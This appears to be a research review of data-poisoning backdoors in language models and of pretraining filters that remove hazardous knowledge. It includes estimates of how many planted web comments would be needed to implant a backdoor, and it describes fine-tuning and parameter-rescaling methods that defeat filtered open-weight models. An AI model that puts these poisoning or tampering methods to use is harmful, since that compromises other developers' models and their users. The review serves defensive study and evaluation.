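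The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus and trained three models on each combination of corpus and document count. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. This behavior is not especially useful to an attacker, but researchers can measure it in a base model without fine-tuning.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so a loss of 3.37 corresponds to a perplexity of about 29. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. The researchers had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

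The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the basic corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They taught it to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters by continuing its training on text that included planted examples. The share of planted text varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of planted examples. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of texts used for one adjustment of the parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that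 the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In a shuffled web corpus, planted pages would be spread across batches anyway.

### Why the count matters more than the share

A trigger is usually a phrase that ordinary pages don't contain, so nearly everything the model learns about what follows it comes from the planted documents. Adding more ordinary pages provides no counterexamples, but training on them changes the parameters, which could gradually remove the backdoor. Larger models also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects may roughly cancel out.

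A false claim is different, because it competes with ordinary text on the same subject. Here is an invented comparison of a trigger with a claim that 1,000 ordinary pages contradict:

| | Planted pages | Ordinary pages with the trigger | Planted share | Ordinary pages on the claim | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corpus | 250 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 20% |
| Corpus ten times larger | 250 | 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 2.4% |

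In the larger corpus, the trigger should work as before, but the claim has lost most of its support, and an attacker would need 2,500 pages to get back to 20%. This suggests that the constant number Souly and colleagues found applies to backdoors and perhaps to claims on subjects that hardly anyone writes about. They did not test false claims, so their result does not show that 250 pages are enough to teach any model any false claim.

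### How many comments that would take

If a backdoor needs 250 documents and each attempt has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because 96.6% of pages have no comment section. The number of comments that someone must actually post is much smaller. Each has a chance of 0.719 × 0.055, or 4%, of surviving extraction and filtering, so about 6,300 would be enough. Both numbers depend on the assumptions:

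| Assumption | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Only pages that need no account | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Quality filter passes 10% instead of 47.1% | 880,000 | 30,000 |
| Extraction removes nine-tenths of the comments it now keeps | 1.9 million | 63,000 |

This calculation combines two experiments that used very different texts. The comments that Graf and colleagues tracked through the filters were about 50 tokens long, while the documents that changed the models averaged 1,680. So 250 comments would contain roughly 12,500 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Souly and colleagues planted. Moderators would also be more likely to notice a long stretch of gibberish than a short, fluent comment, and quality filters would be more likely to reject it. The 190,000 is therefore a rough guide to scale, and nobody has shown that a campaign of that size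 would work.

### Training on planted comments

Graf and colleagues did train models on short texts like their comments, but these texts favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and had no trigger. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of companies, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They checked how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company. Models trained without planted text did this a little more than half the time.

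When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference rose by about 19 points in the base models. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, much of the shift disappeared:

| Parameters | Shift in the base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
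| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The remaining 2.6 points may be little more than noise, since the clean fine-tuned models themselves vary from 51.3% to 56.5%. These results are also for planted text that labels the speakers as in a chat, and a real comment would more likely lack such labels. Without labels, the planted text had almost the same effect on the largest base model, but after fine-tuning the shift was −0.3 points.

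Lower rates still affected the base models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the preference shifted by 18.7 points when planted texts made up 0.01% of the tokens, and by 11.2 points at 0.001%. But these small percentages involve a lot of repetition. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million tokens, all from 40 short texts. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the model trained on each one roughly 26,000 times.

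The 0.1% rate is also unrealistic for comments. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, it would mean almost 6 billion tokens, or about 120 million comments that had survived every filter. The results at 0.001% are more relevant to plausible attacks, though even that rate would require more than a million surviving comments.

### Which planted behaviours survive fine-tuning

Most people use a model only after fine-tuning, so a change that fine-tuning removes matters less. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested four planted behaviours in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data.

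Three of the behaviours persisted. One trigger made the models produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases. A second made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. Without any trigger, the models also favoured certain products or got certain facts wrong. For example, one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

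The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not persist after fine-tuning. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers think their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish backdoor. At 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion, the backdoor still worked after fine-tuning. A million tokens is a little more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

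Souly and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result with their language-switching backdoor. Further training on ordinary text weakened it slowly, while training on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers removed almost all of it. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that oppose it. The researchers say they did not test whether the backdoor persists through realistic fine-tuning.

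The newest evidence is more worrying. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. They planted text in 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus to link a trigger to a harmful command, then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all with clean data.

With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. With the other trigger, it did so for 10.5%. The result for the more effective trigger implies a success rate of at least 8% on a single attempt, but an agent that runs all day makes many attempts. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples and scored about the same as clean models on benchmarks.

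Some effect remained in the largest model even at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, although the researchers trained only one model per setting at the lower rates. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained a similar number of tokens, 420,000.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring a company | 1.3 billion | 2.6 of 19 points left |
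| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion | Up to 100% of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Favouring a product or a false fact | 7 billion | Persists |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7 billion | No measurable increase |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching language after a trigger | 6.9 billion | Almost gone |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 4 billion | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

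Fine-tuning may remove a behaviour best when the fine-tuning data contains its opposite, which could explain part of this pattern. Safety data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the German questions taught the model to answer in English. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains nothing about gibberish after an odd phrase, so it would probably do little to remove that behaviour.

This doesn't explain why a preference for products persisted in one study and nearly vanished in another. The effect of model size also differed between studies. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. With the more effective trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The behaviours, planted texts and fine-tuning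 data all differed, so it is too early to say which trend would hold for a much larger model.

### Medical misinformation

False medical claims can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced some text in the Pile, an open corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, even when the false text made up 0.001% of the tokens.

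Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the vaccine figures from a data-poisoning experiment. Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Because the researchers put the articles directly into the training data, the experiment does not measure how many would have passed a crawler and filters, or what it would cost to publish enough of them.

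The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Hu et al. and Zhang et al. also found that their poisoned models looked normal in ordinary tests, so a good benchmark score is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

If false claims do compete with true ones, some medical subjects should be easier targets than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports how often medical terms occur in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A few hundred planted articles could make up a large part of what a model learns about a rarely mentioned medicine, but only a tiny part of what it learns about blood pressure.

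### How far the results apply to large models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times that size. Souly and colleagues found no clear effect of corpus size over a 43-fold range, which makes a sudden change at Olmo 3's scale unlikely. But they tested only simple behaviours and leave open whether more complicated ones need more documents. Hu and colleagues have since planted a more complicated behaviour, though in smaller models and mostly with 100 million tokens of planted text.

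None of the studies covers the whole route from a real website to a finished model. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments, and the others put their documents straight into the corpus. There are good ethical reasons for this, since a real test would require spamming thousands of sites and perhaps damaging other people's models. As a result, the evidence for each step is better than the evidence for the attack as a whole.

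Existing filters offer only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues expect a toxicity filter to catch some of their harmful answers and a perplexity filter to catch some of the gibberish, but they think fluent product comparisons would pass most filters. Filters also help only where developers apply them, and the developers of the first OLMo models did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

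### Defences against planted text

Graf and colleagues proposed several defences but did not test them. One is to separate comments from the rest of the page during text extraction, then either remove them or filter them more strictly. A filter that scored the comment about gravity on its own would be more likely to flag it than one that scored the whole page. Since most comment pages run on WordPress, rules for a few platforms would address much of the problem.

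Replies make up most of a forum page, so filtering them separately seems the better choice, though a fluent false comment could still pass the filter. Developers would lose less text by dropping all comments from blogs and news sites.

Another proposal is to check provenance, meaning where text came from and who could have written it. Developers could give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. If 3.4% of pages accept comments and 23% of those need no account, this would affect only about 0.8% of pages, so developers would lose little text. But it would mostly affect small sites, and an attacker could respond by registering accounts.

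Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls. If the apple-tree post was unchanged for three years and then gained a comment about a brand of shears, they could keep the old copy or examine the new text more closely. One new comment means very little, because people reply to old posts, but similar comments added to thousands of unrelated pages between two crawls would be much stronger evidence. This check doesn't work for pages that a crawler has stored only once, which include most recent news.

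Site owners can make posting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can comment and removing repetitive posts. Their readers don't want spam either, so they have their own reason to do this. But developers can't rely on it, because nobody maintains many of the pages they collect any more.

Another defence is to check a model's answers after training. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%. The method only works in fields that have such a database, so it would not help with a claim about pruning shears. It also would not help with a backdoor whose trigger never came up during testing.

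Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which remain after fine-tuning. The developer would know the triggers, so testing would be easy, and the results would cover models far larger than most academic groups can afford to train.

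## Filters for dangerous knowledge

A paper on how a flu virus adapts to mammals can help vaccine makers, but also someone who wants to start an epidemic. Toxicity filters miss this kind of text, so some developers now filter by subject, hoping the model never learns the dangerous parts of biology or chemistry.

The more common approach is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse some questions. A clever prompt can get around a refusal, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one with public parameters, can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which attackers undid existing safeguards in at most several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a single adjustment of the parameters. If the base model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which should take longer than removing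 refusals.

Dangerous knowledge is hard to filter out because it overlaps with useful science. Vaccine research and bioweapons research both need ways to grow viruses and measure how they spread, and they share most of their vocabulary. A filter that catches every dangerous page will also remove many useful pages about medicine.

Researchers can't publish a test of how to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins. WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also made a second version that hides the choices and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

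### A blocklist, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They started from 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP had selected as sources of risky knowledge. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check whether each term related to biological risk, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

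A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed this way. In the full pipeline, the rest go to ModernBERT, a transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT scores each document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Building and running the whole pipeline took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which is 0.83% of the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs used to train the language model.

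O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist had a recall of 98%, but that figure is little evidence of how well it works on the open web. The test set consisted of scientific papers, versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so its recall on those web pages was bound to be 100%. The test did not include web pages that discuss a dangerous subject in everyday words.

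The same data give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and classified about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing the risky kind of knowledge. If these labels are correct, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist would remove on its own are harmless.

The classifier keeps some of these pages, but the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set its threshold at only 0.0105. It still removed pages such as a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. With a threshold of 0.5, the two filters together would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents instead of the blocklist's 8.42%.

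### What the filtered models learned

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. They tried different filters in the two phases:

| First phase | Second phase | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
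| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but they still scored about ten points above chance when the choices were shown. This may be because a model can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one.

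The filter in the second row, which O'Brien and colleagues call their strong filter, does not use the classifier. The classifier is meant to keep useful text that would otherwise be removed. Judging by the general scores, this seems to help a little, though most of the difference comes from one test, in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage.

### Attempts to teach the subject back

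To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the risky papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change.

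O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

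The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of risky papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract behind a question. A filtered chatbot that can search the web could also fill gaps in its knowledge, if the information is easy to find. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using a supplied abstract, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences.

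The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text. It made fine-tuning attacks slightly slower by one measure but often raised the models' scores on WMDP-Bio. They suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at guessing.

### How Anthropic got to 33%

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier:

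- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, applied a written policy to each document.
- A much smaller language model learned from labelled examples.
- Two versions of a model, one with extra exposure to harmful text, predicted the same document. If the exposed version did much better, the document probably resembled harmful text.
- FastText scored words and word pairs.
- A list of names associated with weapons gave each document a score for how often they occurred.

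Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered. They added text from a larger pool to the filtered corpus so that both models in each pair had the same number of training examples.

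At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 points, but guessing already gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Filtering removed a third of that lead:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Both accuracies have a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those errors are independent, the reduction is roughly between 28% and 39%. The effect is real, but even the unfiltered model had learned little. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 42% of the lead over chance when the answer choices were shown and all of it when they were hidden, though the models and the selection of questions differed.

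Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology at that threshold. Stricter filtering hurt chemistry and biology most, as one would expect, since those subjects are close to the removed text.

### When the best classifier doesn't help

The researchers also tried a two-step filter that added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier to the small one. The model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter, even though the two-step filter should have been more accurate because it included the classifier that had done best in the test.

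The likely reason is how the test documents were made. Chen and colleagues had no labelled web pages, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the documents. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary science questions. Every document was therefore a direct answer to a single question, written by the same kind of model that later judged it.

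Web pages are messier, and one that looks harmless as a whole may contain a useful detail halfway through a history of the Cold War or in the methods section of a paper on crop disease. In a two-step filter, the second classifier usually decides which of the flagged documents to remove. If the second classifier in this filter did that and cleared such pages by mistake, it would have put back text that the small model had rightly flagged. Chen and colleagues offer the mismatch between synthetic and real documents only as a possible explanation. They also suggest that written instructions may capture this kind of harm less well than labelled examples.

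A gap of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text was weak evidence about which classifier would work better on real text. The researchers also read samples of what their filter had flagged and found them correctly flagged. This suggests good precision but doesn't show how much the filter missed.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A gardening page might contain the sentence "Wear gloves, because soil in a cut can cause tetanus, and clean your shears." A filter that removes medical documents has to either discard the whole page or keep the remark about tetanus. GPT-2 learned some French from fragments about this long, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens.

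They tested two ways of doing this. Loss masking keeps "tetanus" as context for the following words but skips that token in the training loss, so the model gets no practice predicting it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. These models were too small to show any real skill with weapons, so the researchers used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the related subject to protect.

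To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

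Rathi and Radford measured the compute slowdown from filtering, which is how many times more compute a filtered model takes to train than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model $\sqrt{7000} \approx 84$ times smaller, with about 21 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend beyond the measured range. Even so, token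 filtering reduces the model's ability to predict medical text much more than document filtering does.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, but they did not do noticeably worse on tests outside biology and medicine. When the researchers asked everyday health questions, a model with token filtering might reply that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect.

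### Teaching a model to refuse what it never learned

Earlier studies found that removing toxic text can make it harder to teach a model to respond to toxic requests, which is one reason to keep such text and label it instead. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge has the same effect. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes telling them apart easy, because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is different, since most of its words also occur in harmless text.

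Filtering left the models bad at telling one area of medicine from another. A developer who wanted a model to discuss neurology but not infectious disease probably could not remove both subjects from the training data and then rely on refusal training to separate them.

### What wrong labels cost

The labels for weapons-related text will be worse than those for medicine, because fewer people can recognise it. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's verdicts at random. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the original labels. If $a$ is its accuracy and $r$ is the share of verdicts flipped, the new error rate is

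$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$ and $r = 0.1$, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell steeply with the first few extra errors, when the labels were nearly right, and then levelled off.

They propose removing far more text. In an invented example, 5% of a corpus is medical, and a poor classifier removes 99% of the medical tokens along with 40% of everything else. Medical text falls to about 0.09% of what remains. The filter also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large model can learn most of the same things from the other 60%. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, heavier filtering gave, at sufficient scale, a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping the rest. It also made every model somewhat worse at the subjects it was meant to keep.

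Token classifiers also have an advantage over document classifiers when good labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier, then used its labels to train a stronger model. The second model outperformed the first when they classified tokens, but did worse than the first when they classified whole documents.

### Using the removed text against the subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the training data and also use some of the removed text to push the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that raises the loss on medical documents instead of lowering it, a technique called gradient ascent.

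They also used FineWeb-Edu and medicine. A classifier ranked the documents, and they removed the most medical ones until these made up 20% of the tokens. The top quarter of the removed text served for the gradient ascent. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed papers an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
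|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

(The unlearning method, RMU, fine-tunes a finished model to turn its internal representation of the subject into noise.)

At the largest size, gradient ascent multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. It had modest side effects, raising the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering.

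Even 20 times as much text is still a small amount, though. At 1,200 tokens per page, the average in the DCLM pool, 100,000 tokens is about 80 web pages and 2.09 million is about 1,700. Anyone can download that much medical text quickly. Genuinely dangerous text should be much harder to collect, so a factor of 20 could matter more there.

Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack, with about 16 million tokens at the largest size. By the end, the model with gradient ascent did no worse on medical questions than the one with token filtering, so gradient ascent's advantage was mostly in the early part of the attack. They also used weaker gradient ascent and heavier token filtering at the largest size than at the others, so the last column is not fully comparable with the rest.

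These numbers are far lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer WMDP-Bio questions.

The table also doesn't fully support the claim that filtering gets better with scale. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown grew with model size, but in the table the work needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew. A larger filtered model may be further behind an unfiltered model of the same size yet need no more text than a smaller one to catch up, because larger models learn more from each example.

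### Whether missing knowledge is hard to restore

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question the reasoning behind all of these defences. They accept that a filter can keep information out of a model, but argue that this alone can't guarantee that an attack will be slow, because the speed of fine-tuning also depends on how the model stores its parameters.

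A model whose output is the product of two numbers, $q$ and $k$, shows why. One step of gradient descent changes the product roughly in proportion to $q^2 + k^2$:

| $q$ | $k$ | Output $qk$ | $q^2 + k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1 | About 64 |

Both versions give the same output, but the second changes 32 times as much in a single step. Transformers contain pairs like this because they compare tokens by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. An attacker can scale up all the queries and scale down all the keys without changing the model's answers. This rescaling takes one pass through the parameters that produce the queries and keys, and requires no training data.

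Rosati and colleagues measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two things are statistically independent. If a perfect filter removes an independently chosen set of harmful documents, the finished model has zero mutual information with those documents, and rescaling the model doesn't change that. A guarantee based on mutual information alone would therefore have to hold for the fastest version of the model.

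They also construct a simple case in which the guarantee is worthless. A model has useful internal features, but its last layer is set to ignore them. Its output is the same for every input and so reveals nothing about the right answers, yet one training step can reconnect the last layer to those features. Training on harmless biology text could leave a filtered model with such features.

To test this in practice, Rosati and colleagues took the *Deep Ignorance* model with the strong filter and the unfiltered one, and fine-tuned both on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, three times each:

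| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

They conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the models stored their parameters, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tampering after allowing for this. The theory is sound on its own terms, but the experiment doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. An attacker would use the fastest version of each model, so the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows. The two models did equally well on the questions they had trained on, where memorising is enough, but the filtered model was still six points behind on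 other questions. Rescaling closed about 60% of the original gap, and with three runs per model, the remaining difference could be real or noise.

The slowed-down unfiltered model would not be much of a defence either, because an attacker could scale it back. But the last row does show that a slow attack doesn't prove the knowledge is missing.

The test was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used plain gradient descent. The effect could differ with optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter. Rosati and colleagues limit their experimental conclusion to these runs. Rescaling leaves a model's answers unchanged until fine-tuning begins, so it doesn't affect the evidence that filtered models know less at release. Developers who want to claim more than that need to test attacks that search for the version of the model that fine-tunes fastest.

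### The gap to the largest models

None of these five studies attacked a filtered model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, about 1/16,000 of the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current runs. Chen and colleagues call their model medium-sized without giving a parameter count, and they leave fine-tuning attacks to future work.

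A larger corpus also contains more dangerous documents for a filter to miss, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, or from a few that a search tool supplies. In that case, filtering would work better with scale up to some point and then worse. A strong model might also work out missing steps from the ordinary science that the filter is meant to keep. Multiple-choice tests on small models can't show whether stronger models would do either, and none of the five studies measured whether a filtered model gives less practical help to someone working in a laboratory.

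Several developers of the largest models say they filter pretraining text for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

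## Labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Deleting text about how to grow a virus makes sense, because a model that has never learned how to do it can't explain it to anyone. Deleting insults and threats makes less sense, because a chatbot has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one, and a model trained without abusive text may be worse at this. Some researchers therefore keep harmful text and label it, rewrite it or balance it with better examples.

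### What toxicity filtering costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured this cost on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents instead. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions on subjects unrelated to toxicity:

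| Documents removed | Text left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text, were the best at identifying toxicity on every test set.

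Having less text may explain part of the loss in question answering, but scores rose with the inverse filter, which also removed text. One reason may be that toxic documents are often long and well written. In the Pile, the other corpus in the study, books were the most toxic part and among the highest in predicted quality.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task, which isn't how developers make a chatbot. Their results therefore don't show whether toxic text in pretraining also helps developers control a general-purpose model later.

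### Adding 4chan to the training data

Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, with two training runs for each share. Every model was trained on the same amount of clean text from C4.

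They expected toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with bluntness, for example, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from bluntness. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled with the others as its share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more separately, so developers could suppress it with less damage to everything else.

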